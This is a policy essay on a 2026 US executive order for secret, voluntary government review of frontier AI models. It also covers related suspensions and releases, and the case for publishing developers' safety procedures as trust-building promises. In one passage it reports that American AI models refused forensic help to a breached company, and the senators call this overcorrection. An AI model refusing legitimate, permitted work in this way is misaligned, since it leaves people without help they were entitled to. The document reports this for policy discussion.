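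The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or both. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) interprets it as giving the director the final decision on each model. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so Millbrook might not learn how Tern scored.

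If the order does cover Tern, Millbrook can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the day Millbrook plans to release it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get the model early and can use it to find and patch flaws in important systems. News reports tend to describe the period as 30 days before release, but the order sets no length for the partner stage, so Millbrook could keep Tern with its partners for a day or for two months before selling it to everyone.

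Millbrook and the government choose the partners together. The order gives a purpose, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but no criteria. Elsewhere it says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These operators would make sensible partners, but no places are reserved for them.

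The order doesn't specify what happens if government testers find something alarming in Tern in the third week, and it gives nobody the power to delay the release. The section states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Millbrook also couldn't use the order to challenge a determination in court, because a closing clause, routine in executive orders, states that the order creates no enforceable rights.

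The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which sets out how companies take part. Nothing in the order prevented the White House from publishing at least an edited version of the framework.

### How the review became voluntary

The window for government access was longer, at 90 days, in an earlier draft that Trump walked away from in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

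Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, gave a fuller account in a letter that became public on 6 October. *Democrats question Big Tech's influence on Trump's AI policy* (Li Dan, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarised the letter. According to the senators, the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan in May with a compulsory 60-day government assessment, followed by 75 days in which only a limited set of users could have the model. The government could have blocked any model whose risk it judged unacceptable. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the plan became voluntary and narrower. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI then reportedly raised concerns with Trump, after which a 90-day period was cut to 30 days.

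The senators were relying on press reports and asked for the administration's records partly to check those reports. The sequence of events is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it. This administration disliked regulation anyway and had a legal reason to avoid a compulsory scheme. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would have stopped one immediately.

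### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and warned that it was unusually good at hacking. By June the company also had Mythos 5 and a public version of that model, Fable 5.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department used a rarely invoked export-control power, and the directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. These details come from the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), in which Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators questioned the administration about its recent interventions.

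The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. The concern was later described as only a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things it is supposed to refuse. The department and Anthropic then negotiated privately. On 26 June Mythos 5 became available again to a defined set of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely.

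Anthropic presumably found out during those 18 days what the department wanted. Outsiders got only some dates and the word "jailbreak", which explains little because researchers find jailbreaks in almost every model they examine. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to take a model off the market, most models on sale are at risk. If Fable 5 had a worse problem, nobody has told the public what it was or how Anthropic fixed it. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

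The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the directive a stark contradiction of the executive order. The order's text makes the contradiction less clear, because it says only that its own section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and another clause preserves every agency's existing powers. A company could have correctly concluded that the order created no licence and still lost its model ten days later under a different law.

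### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to selected partners, it released the model only to a small group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his announcement with "Bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited preview. OpenAI's explanation gave no technical reason for the request.

Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who was participating. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis from a risk-intelligence firm, says that the government vetted the partners, which would have let officials decide who took part. In either case, OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement and said that such a process should not become the norm.

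On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The White House said that no approval was "required or granted".

Both statements could be accurate. If officials asked OpenAI to wait and later withdrew the request, they gave no legal approval, but OpenAI still launched only after they stopped objecting. Because OpenAI didn't refuse, its case doesn't show whether the request was really a requirement. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken a rival's models off the market, which the Center for American Progress sees as an implicit threat behind every later request. After 12 June, officials would not have needed to threaten OpenAI explicitly, and there is no public evidence that they did.

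### A finished framework that few people have read

In early August an official said that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Later that month the White House showed the text to a selected group of technology companies.

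Little had changed by 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that companies did not have to publish their results or even disclose that they had taken part, but Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. The White House did not comment.

Outsiders can therefore follow only part of the Astra decision. OpenAI published its definition of Critical and announced that Astra had met it, but the NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is secret. Astra is very likely a covered model, given what OpenAI said about its hacking ability, but outsiders can't confirm that. They also can't find out what the government's testers found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result before it began the release.

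The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed several open questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

| Part of the review | Known from the order | Known from press reports and public statements | Not public in mid-October 2026 |
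|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Nothing about its content | The tasks and the threshold |
| Designation | The NSA director decides, after consulting others | OpenAI says it submitted GPT-6 Astra | Which models the director has designated |
| Government access | Voluntary; up to 30 days before release to partners | A draft allowed 90 days | What officials do when they find a serious danger |
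| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | OpenAI told the government who its GPT-5.6 partners were | The criteria for choosing them |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | Senators have asked what remedy companies have | Whether the framework offers one |
| Disclosure | Assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Companies need not publish results or admit taking part | The framework itself |

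### The case for secrecy

The White House gave CBS News no explanation, so the arguments for secrecy have to come from the order and from other people, including some who dislike the result.

The case for secrecy is strong for the benchmark. A test of hacking ability is made up of hacking tasks, so anyone who reads it learns which attacks American intelligence takes seriously and, from the gaps, which ones it may have missed. Hickok, otherwise very critical of the order, accepts that classification keeps adversaries from working out "which exploits the government can and can't detect". If some of the tasks rely on unpatched flaws, publication would give attackers working targets. The NSA also knows more than almost anyone about how states break into each other's systems, and it could hardly put that knowledge into a public test, so the realistic alternative to a secret benchmark might be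 a much worse one. Secrecy may also make the test harder to game.

Confidentiality also encourages companies to participate. A company that submits an unreleased model hands over its most valuable property, and the order promises to protect intellectual property and limit use and disclosure. Some companies would stay away if participating let rivals work out their launch dates, and the order does not let the government compel them. The trusted partners also need some privacy. An attacker who learned that a particular water company would spend the next month patching its systems with a new model would have a reason to strike before the work began.

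Officials who wrote a procedure in 60 days will also have made mistakes in it, and they can correct an unpublished text without a public fight over each change.

These reasons justify withholding the benchmark, many of the results and probably the list of partners. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the framework. Publishing how long a review takes, which office handles it or whether a company may reply to a finding before officials act on it would not reveal an undetected exploit. The argument about correcting mistakes also applies to the framework, but a government can revise a published document, as the companies do with theirs.

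Britain has shown that a government can test unreleased models and publish some of what it finds without publishing the tests themselves. In late 2024 its AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on early versions of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports compared the models with earlier ones on biological, cyber and software tasks. The British institute also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, but withholds sensitive details. It advises companies and doesn't decide whether they may release a model.

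The American counterpart, now called CAISI, was also publishing reports. Hickok cites news from June, days after Trump signed the order, that the administration had asked CAISI to stop.

### Companies that have read the rules

Smaller and open-source companies were largely absent from the August preview conversations, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Gold (2026) first reported, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. The coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains.

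For example, suppose Millbrook attended the preview and a smaller rival did not. Millbrook knows what the government will ask for, so it can prepare the paperwork while Tern is still in training, set aside the right number of days and give its investors a launch date. The rival can ask officials whether its model is covered, because the order allows any developer to do so, but it learns how the process works only after the review begins. If that happens three weeks before a planned launch, the launch slips. The rival can still enter the market, but the same review costs it more than it costs Millbrook, and it has less money to cover that cost.

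Open-source developers face a different difficulty, because the order assumes that the developer controls access at each stage as a model goes to the government, then to partners, then to everyone else. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control on the day of release, because anyone can keep a copy. The review may need special rules for open-weight models. If the framework contains any, officials decided on them without hearing much from the people the rules affect.

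The preview has a reasonable defence. The order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers", and it made sense to begin with the companies whose models were likely to be covered. In the summer of 2026 few small companies were building models close in capability to Mythos or Astra, so the number that lost out directly may be tiny. That number will probably grow, since smaller developers tend to reach a given level of capability some time after the leaders do. Unless the NSA keeps raising its threshold, more of them will cross it each year.

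The trusted partners also gain an advantage. A bank that gets a covered model early can find its own weaknesses before criminals have the same tool, while another bank has to wait. Some organisation has to go first, and the order's purpose of protecting critical infrastructure is a decent reason to choose one over another. But without published criteria, the second bank can't find out how to qualify.

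The easiest objection to secrecy to address is that it gives incumbents an advantage. The White House has already shown the framework to some companies but not to their competitors, so the text can hardly be too sensitive for other developers to see. Publishing what those companies saw would quickly remove their advantage.

### Unequal treatment and the lack of an appeal

In June the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. There may be a good technical reason for the difference, and a consistent rule could produce both outcomes. Fable 5 was already available to the public when officials learned of the jailbreak, whereas GPT-5.6 was still unreleased, so OpenAI could start with a limited release.

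The administration's relations with the two companies could also explain it. Anthropic had been in a legal and political fight with the Department of Defense since February, and the government was trying in court to have the company designated a "supply chain risk". Hickok quotes a post by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasting that his department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks this history leaves little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

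In his article for the Center, Conner imagines the administration accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. If the criteria were published, readers could at least judge whether a political party might qualify. The lack of published criteria also hurts honest officials. If the Commerce Department held Anthropic to the same standard it would have applied to anyone else, it has no document to show that.

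The five senators asked for such a standard. They asked how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability, and both from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked how it will treat developers with comparable models consistently, and whether a company gets notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and some form of appeal.

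A voluntary review arguably needs no appeal process, because a company that disagrees can ignore it, but that argument has been weaker since 12 June. Just Security is confident that the courts would strike down an unlawful permit scheme, but that would require somebody to bring a case. A company that goes along with a request has little to challenge in court, and one that sells services to the government has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with it.

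Other oversight is also limited. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

### Customers who cannot plan

The senators worried mainly about customers who could suddenly lose a model through no fault of their own. A hospital that had built Fable 5 into its scheduling software in June, for example, would have lost it in an afternoon. If a business or an allied government can't predict when an American model will become unavailable, the senators argued, it will plan around the uncertainty, perhaps by choosing a Chinese model that it can download and keep. RANE made a similar point about handing Chinese rivals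 a victory.

The senators' evidence is suggestive at best. They report that shares in a Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the suspension, but a share price reflects many things and is weak evidence of what customers did. They also mention a company that OpenAI's models had broken into in July, which used a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused to help with the forensic work. Those refusals caused a real problem, but the senators only suggest that American developers may be overcorrecting out of fear of a secret government process.

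Publication would have helped only somewhat with the outage itself. A government that discovers an urgent danger may have to act without warning, even if it has published its rules. But if Anthropic had known that the government might restrict a model by nationality, it could have built a way to check nationality, and many American customers might have kept their access. The hospital could also have asked its supplier for a backup.

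Customers would need to see more than the framework. The June suspension of Fable 5 came from export-control law, which the executive order neither created nor limited, so the White House could publish the full framework and still leave customers uncertain about that power. The senators asked in their letter which legal authorities the administration intends to use, and whether they include export controls on foreign nationals inside the country.

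### The demands for publication

The senators wrote on 3 August to ask for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Two days later, De Mooy (2026) asked her own questions in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The coalition sent its letter in September. Warren and Blumenthal asked the Treasury on 28 September to explain the secret testing arrangement, and wrote again in the first week of October.

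Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) presented that second letter as a sign that Democrats were not giving up. The letter asked for records of meetings with companies, the successive drafts of the order and the answers to a 31-item questionnaire that officials had reportedly sent to the industry. It also asked what the government's tests currently measure and what happens when a model fails them, with a deadline of 19 October. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs based only on trust in institutions.

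The administration did publish a second arrangement, a voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. It commits them to internal controls, an internal team to carry them out, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised the accord's flexibility and noted that publication might let the Federal Trade Commission act against a company that broke its commitments. Cato, a libertarian think tank, also complained that the text is clear about the companies' responsibilities but not about when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. Critics on the left had found the same gaps in the review.

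Officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced deadlines, all for the companies' side of the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, those chairs will be able to subpoena the documents that Democratic senators requested by letter during the autumn.

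## Whether publication earns trust

Michelle Donelan expected openness to make the British public trust AI models. Three years later, the Federation of American Scientists did not want the public to have to rely on trust in institutions alone. A published procedure could satisfy both if it gave people good evidence about which developers deserve their trust.

### From a published rule to justified trust

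Suppose Millbrook publishes its trigger of 20 tasks out of 40, along with the rule that no model above the trigger goes on sale until the security work is finished. A reader learns that Tern solved 22 tasks and that the security work is two months late, so she predicts a delay. She has reason to think somewhat better of Millbrook if it delays Tern, and much worse of it if it releases Tern on schedule. After five or six models, her trust or distrust is justified because it rests on a track record rather than a first impression.

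This only works if the rule is specific enough to predict from and Millbrook hasn't quietly changed it since she read it. She also has to see the score, to tell whether the trigger applied, and the decision, to compare it with the rule.

She learns most from decisions where following the rule costs the developer money, because careful and careless developers alike will release a harmless model.

### An invented example with numbers

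Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how large these changes of opinion should be. All the numbers here are invented. Half of developers are careful and half are careless. A careful developer publishes its procedure with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.6. The probability that a developer is careful, given that it has published, is then

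(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

Publishing raises the reader's probability that a developer is careful only from 0.5 to 0.6, because most careless developers publish too. For a developer that does not publish, the same calculation gives 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2, which is a larger change. When most companies publish, a company loses much more trust by refusing than it gains by publishing.

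Even the small gain may not last. As O'Neill pointed out in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because others won't fall for a deception they can see. If publishing wins customers, more of the careless developers will publish. Once 85% of them do, publishing raises a reader's probability that a developer is careful only from 0.5 to about 0.51.

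If a law makes everyone publish, both probabilities become 1, the reader's estimate stays at 0.5, and she learns nothing from the fact that a developer has published. Large developers in California have been in roughly this position since January 2026. The law still helps her because she can read documents that some companies would otherwise not have published, but she has to judge those companies by what they wrote and what they do. A company can still distinguish itself by promising more than the law requires, as long as a careless rival would find the promise expensive to copy.

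Suppose the reader thinks Millbrook is careful with probability 0.6, and Millbrook finishes a new model. Half of all new models score above the trigger, whoever makes them. A careful developer holds back a model that scores above the trigger with probability 0.9, and a careless one does so with probability 0.3. Both release any model that scores below the trigger.

| What the reader sees | Probability that the developer is careful |
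|---|---|
| Score above the trigger, model held back | 0.82 |
| Score below the trigger, model released | 0.60 |
| Score above the trigger, model released | 0.18 |
| Score not published, model released | 0.49 |

The last row shows that keeping scores private helps careless developers and hurts careful ones. A developer that broke its own rule ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.18, while one that followed the rule and released a safe model also ends up at 0.49, when it could have stayed at 0.60. A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to publish its scores.

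Real readers don't know any of these probabilities, and "careful" combines qualities, such as reliability and competence, that don't always occur together. A company could follow a bad rule scrupulously for years. Its record would then be good evidence of its reliability but poor evidence of its competence, and the reader would have to judge the rule itself or find someone who could.

### O'Neill's doubts about transparency

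Onora O'Neill puts trustworthiness before trust. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she says the hard part is matching the two, so that people trust the trustworthy and mistrust the rest. Publication is useful as far as it helps people do this, and she doubts that it helps much.

In their briefing note, O'Neill and Bardrick describe transparency as "only a matter of putting content in the public domain". It gives institutions some incentive to behave well, but people with little time or expertise often can't find, understand or assess the content. They want institutions to communicate in a way that lets the audience follow and test their claims. Most readers of OpenAI's framework could not tell whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, however clearly OpenAI had written the definition.

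Her 2009 lecture gives two examples of how disclosure fails. Patients sign thorough consent forms that they can't understand, which protects the hospital from liability. School league tables are easy to understand but misleading, because they treat a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other. A developer that summarises a long framework for the public has to make the summary readable without making it misleading.

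O'Neill also found it striking that polls reported falling trust during the same decades in which institutions faced growing demands for accountability. But she later wrote in *Accountable Institutions, Trustworthy Cultures* (O'Neill, 2017) that the polls usually provide little evidence of a decline, and that they record general attitudes to bankers or judges rather than people's judgements about a particular banker or judge. The historical pattern is therefore weak evidence about whether publication earns trust.

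Her argument about rules is better. Rules are always incomplete, she writes, and adding detail never removes the need for judgement. People who work under too many rules may put all their effort into compliance and lose sight of the larger purpose. A midwife told one inquiry that the paperwork for a birth took longer than the delivery. Readers of Millbrook's framework should therefore expect even an honest and competent company to surprise them sometimes, when a case comes up that the rules didn't settle. They then have to work out whether the company used good judgement or is making an excuse.

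Publication can also make people less honest. *Transparency is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2022) quotes O'Neill's argument, from her 2002 Reith Lectures, that people who know that everything they write will become public may massage the truth. Something similar happened with medical devices in Europe. According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), the European Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible, without weighing economic considerations. Because manufacturers were never going to ignore costs, some consultants advised them to keep their economic reasoning in a separate document. The file for the assessors then left out part of the real decision. That file went to certifiers and not to the public, and the rule was close to impossible to follow, so the case is as much a warning about unworkable rules as about disclosure.

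Nguyen thinks experts who won't invent reasons for the public may cause a worse problem. They may restrict themselves to reasons the public can follow, and stop using much of what they know. He gives the example of Charity Navigator, a website that for years rated charities mainly on how much of each donation reached the people it was meant for. This looked sensible to donors, including Nguyen. Charities responded by cutting overheads, sometimes until they couldn't hire the specialists they needed. At Millbrook, a tester might find Tern's answers worrying in a way she can't yet explain. If Tern scored 18, she may let it through because that score is easier to defend in public than a hunch.

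There are decent replies to both. Most people will never read a framework, but they don't have to, because, as O'Neill herself observes, people judge trustworthiness indirectly all the time. Investors rely on a clean audit and parents on a school inspection report. A few competent readers can evaluate AI frameworks for everyone else, as Stelling and her colleagues did when they scored twelve of them. The public then has to decide whether to trust the scorers, who have their own biases, but several independent scorers are easier to find than several independent sources on what happened inside Millbrook.

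A developer can also deal with Nguyen's problem in how it words the rule. Millbrook could state that a score above 20 always stops a release and that a lower score never guarantees one. The tester could then act on her hunch without breaking the rule. OpenAI did much the same when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which its published rules didn't require. Millbrook's rule would still block a model that scored 22, even if someone had a hunch that it was fine. That hunch may be right, but commercial pressure pushes people towards thinking a model is fine.

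Nguyen accepts that transparency works against corruption and bias, which can be found in the same unexplained judgements as expertise, and he still recommends it where the stakes are high and corruption is likely. Releasing a frontier model fits that description fairly well, given the possible harms and the commercial pressure on the people who decide. The argument for leaving experts alone is much stronger in the case Nguyen himself complains about, having to measure the success of his university's philosophy students.

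### Giving reasons to people who disagree

A reader might understand Millbrook's rule, see that the company followed it, and still think the trigger should have been 10. But publication could give her grounds to accept the decision as legitimate, meaning that the company made it in a way she can respect.

The ethicist Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on this problem in health care, where somebody has to decide which treatments a limited budget will cover. Daniels (2000) recounts in *Accountability for reasonableness* that some countries first set up commissions to agree on principles, but the principles were too general to settle real cases. People reasonably disagree, for example, about how much priority to give the worst off, and a commission could not end that disagreement. Daniels concluded that people who disagree about principles might still agree on a fair process.

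Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update also called *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for one:

- **Publicity.** Decision makers are fully open about the grounds for their decisions.
- **Relevance.** Those grounds are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant.
- **Revisability.** Decision makers can change a decision in response to new evidence and arguments.
- **Enforcement.** Something ensures that they meet the first three conditions.

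These ideas influenced how NICE, the British body that advises on which treatments are worth funding, takes social values into account.

The American government's suspension of Fable 5 does badly by this standard. Because the Commerce Department did not disclose its grounds, nobody outside the government could judge whether they were relevant, and customers who had lost the model had no way to challenge the order. The five senators who questioned the administration asked for much of what Daniels and Sabin recommend.

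The relevance condition would also have ruled out the Millbrook chief executive's reason for wanting to release Tern early, which was that a rival was about to launch. That explains why an early release would help Millbrook, but it gives people who might die in an attack no reason to accept the extra risk.

Daniels places his and Sabin's approach between explicit rationing, which applies stated principles, and implicit rationing, which leaves the principles unstated. Decision makers can begin without a written rule or settled principles and develop the principles through real cases, provided they are open about their reasoning each time. By that standard, a developer that follows an informal procedure but fully explains every decision in public does better than one that has a fifty-page framework but explains none of its decisions.

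But reasons published afterwards are easy to tailor. If Millbrook had released Tern and then explained that 22 out of 40 was reassuringly low, a reader who didn't know about the trigger might have believed it. Rules published in advance are therefore better evidence of whether a company keeps its word, though published reasons do more to justify a decision to people who dislike it. Reasons can come to work like rules, because a company that has called 22 too high will find it awkward to call 24 acceptable the following year.

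The conditions are harder to apply to AI companies than to hospitals. People arguing about a health budget at least share the aim of meeting patients' needs fairly. A shareholder in Millbrook and a stranger exposed to its mistakes may share no such aim, which makes it harder to say which reasons are relevant. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, argue that society needs ways of making decisions about AI that everyone will see as legitimate, even when they disagree about the trade-offs. Their argument establishes the need but doesn't show that these four conditions would meet it, since a company could satisfy all four and still set its trigger far too high.

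Daniels also writes that there "must be no secrets where justice is involved". Taken literally, this would rule out the NSA's classified benchmark, but a less literal reading is workable. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, readers learned the reason for the decision without learning about any particular security flaw.

### What happens when people see more

Political scientists have run experiments on whether openness about decisions makes people trust public bodies more. The results give little reason to expect a large gain.

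Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment on trust in regulators, whose work resembles the review of AI models more than most government work does. For *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,546 Dutch adults. Each person read about the financial markets regulator, the health care inspectorate or the education inspectorate. A control group got only general information about the agency. The other four groups read about a decision on whether to punish a rule-breaker or show leniency, and three of them were also told more about how the agency had decided, why, or both. The researchers defined trust as how far people considered the agency competent, well-meaning and honest.

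Learning about the decision significantly increased trust in the education and health inspectorates, but not in the financial regulator. Explaining the reasons had a larger effect than other kinds of openness only for the education inspectorate. Each of the fifteen groups had only about a hundred people, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences between kinds of openness.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2014), De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues asked people to react to a description of a school adopting new rules of conduct. Some participants read the reasons for the rules and others saw the deliberations. According to the summary by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, people accepted the decision more readily when they knew the reasons, but seeing the deliberations didn't help. This fits Daniels and Sabin's emphasis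 on grounds. It also suggests that a developer would gain more acceptance by explaining why it released a model than by publishing the minutes of its safety committee.

A published safety framework, though, mainly describes in advance the steps a company will follow. The evidence on whether describing procedures increases trust is mixed. The Dutch team cites a 2018 experiment by Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen in which information about a decision-making procedure increased trust in local government, contrary to what the school experiment would suggest.

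Jenny de Fine Licht has also argued that the effect of openness depends on the subject of the decision. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014), she noted findings that openness can reduce the perceived legitimacy of political decisions, and argued that openness is less effective when a decision trades off human life, death or well-being. People do sometimes react angrily when officials make such trade-offs explicit. Decisions about frontier models can involve these trade-offs because they can mean accepting some chance of mass casualties. If she is right, results from schools probably overstate how much trust AI developers would gain by publishing.

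The effect of openness on trust may also depend on the country. *The effect of transparency on trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three similar experiments in the Netherlands and three in South Korea. They tested openness about decision making, the content of policies and policy results, and varied how complete, flattering and usable the information was. Openness had a subdued and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers attribute the difference to national culture, including attitudes to unequal power. That is plausible, but the countries differ in many other ways, and comparing only two countries can't separate the effect of culture from the effects of those other differences.

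Most people will know no more than that a framework exists, and that probably won't earn their trust. *Latent transparency and trust in government*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, reports two survey experiments on whether people trust American agencies more when made aware of their rights under the Freedom of Information Act. Awareness tended to make no difference, or to go with slightly lower trust.

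None of these experiments involved an AI company, and they measured what people thought shortly after reading something, while the reader of Millbrook's framework forms her opinion over several models and several years. An agency's average trust score is also the wrong measure of whether publication works. In the invented example, three quarters of developers publish and the reader puts each of them at 0.6, while the quarter that stay silent are at 0.2. The average is still 0.5, although she can now tell the two groups apart somewhat better. If people begin with a roughly accurate view of an industry, good evidence should raise their trust in some companies and lower it in others, leaving the average unchanged.

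A more useful experiment would give all participants the same published rule, then tell half that the developer had followed it at considerable cost and the other half that the developer had broken it by releasing the model. If publication works, trust should rise in the first group and fall in the second, even if the average doesn't change.

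## Published procedures as promises, and what happens when they change

When a developer publishes its safety decision procedure, it promises to decide that way in future, including when doing so costs money. It can keep the promise, break it or rewrite it. Rewriting is the hardest to judge, because a developer may change a rule after learning it was wrong or finding it was expensive.

### Why a developer may want to bind itself

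Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one of their examples. A government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built the houses, defending them is worth the money. Builders can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement. The government's best plan changes once the houses are built, even though its aims and information stay the same. Kydland and Prescott argued that policymakers can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing whatever looks best each time.

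Millbrook has a similar problem. Before it trains Tern, it benefits from announcing that it won't sell any model above the trigger until the security work is finished. Its engineers take the deadline seriously and cautious customers sign up. By the time Tern is ready and a rival is about to release, Millbrook already has most of those benefits, and waiting seems to have only disadvantages. Anyone who foresees this will discount the announcement unless Millbrook would lose a lot by breaking it.

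Frontier developers have mostly made promises of this kind as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the first responsible scaling policies and joined Anthropic in January 2025, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. A company that doubts the capability will arrive soon gives up little by agreeing to this. Its reasons to back out are strongest later, when it may have to delay a valuable model.

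### When a promise holds

A simple inequality shows what publication adds. A self-interested developer keeps a promise when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from breaking it.

All the numbers here are invented. Releasing Tern two months early would earn Millbrook $40 million if its rival waits. If the rival releases, Millbrook would also lose customers by waiting, so an early release is worth $120 million. Being caught breaking the rule would cost $200 million in lost business and departing staff.

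| Situation | Chance of detection | Expected cost of breaking the rule | Gain | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule kept internal, rival waits | 10% | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| Rule published but vague, rival waits | 15% | $30 million | $40 million | No |
| Precise rule published, rival waits | 50% | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Precise rule published, rival releases | 50% | $100 million | $120 million | No |
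| Precise rule and test scores published, rival releases | 90% | $180 million | $120 million | Yes |

Publication helps by making a broken promise more likely to be detected, and it helps more if Millbrook also publishes the score. California's fines are too small to affect these figures much, so nearly all the pressure comes from reputation. A company that cares about the harm itself would keep its promise in some of the rows marked "No".

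The table also shows why rivals need to read each other's promises. Millbrook's precise rule holds if the rival waits, but not otherwise. If the rival faces the same numbers, each company will keep its promise as long as it expects the other to, and it can't base that expectation on a promise it hasn't seen.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's promises, and they can copy weaker ones too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining the policy's latest major revision, Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. They might have done so anyway, since the British government was asking for such policies at the same time.

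The inequality leaves out the option of changing the rule. If openly revising it costs Millbrook $60 million in lost trust, Millbrook will do so whenever the rival is about to release, even in the last row of the table. A promise therefore binds a developer only if every way out of it, including revision, costs more than keeping it.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced beyond its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly removed that general pledge in the third version of the policy.

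The pledge had always been conditional. The first version made an exception only for an extreme emergency, but the second version, of October 2024, broadened it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still believed that Anthropic had bound itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the revision, Karnofsky (2026) accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

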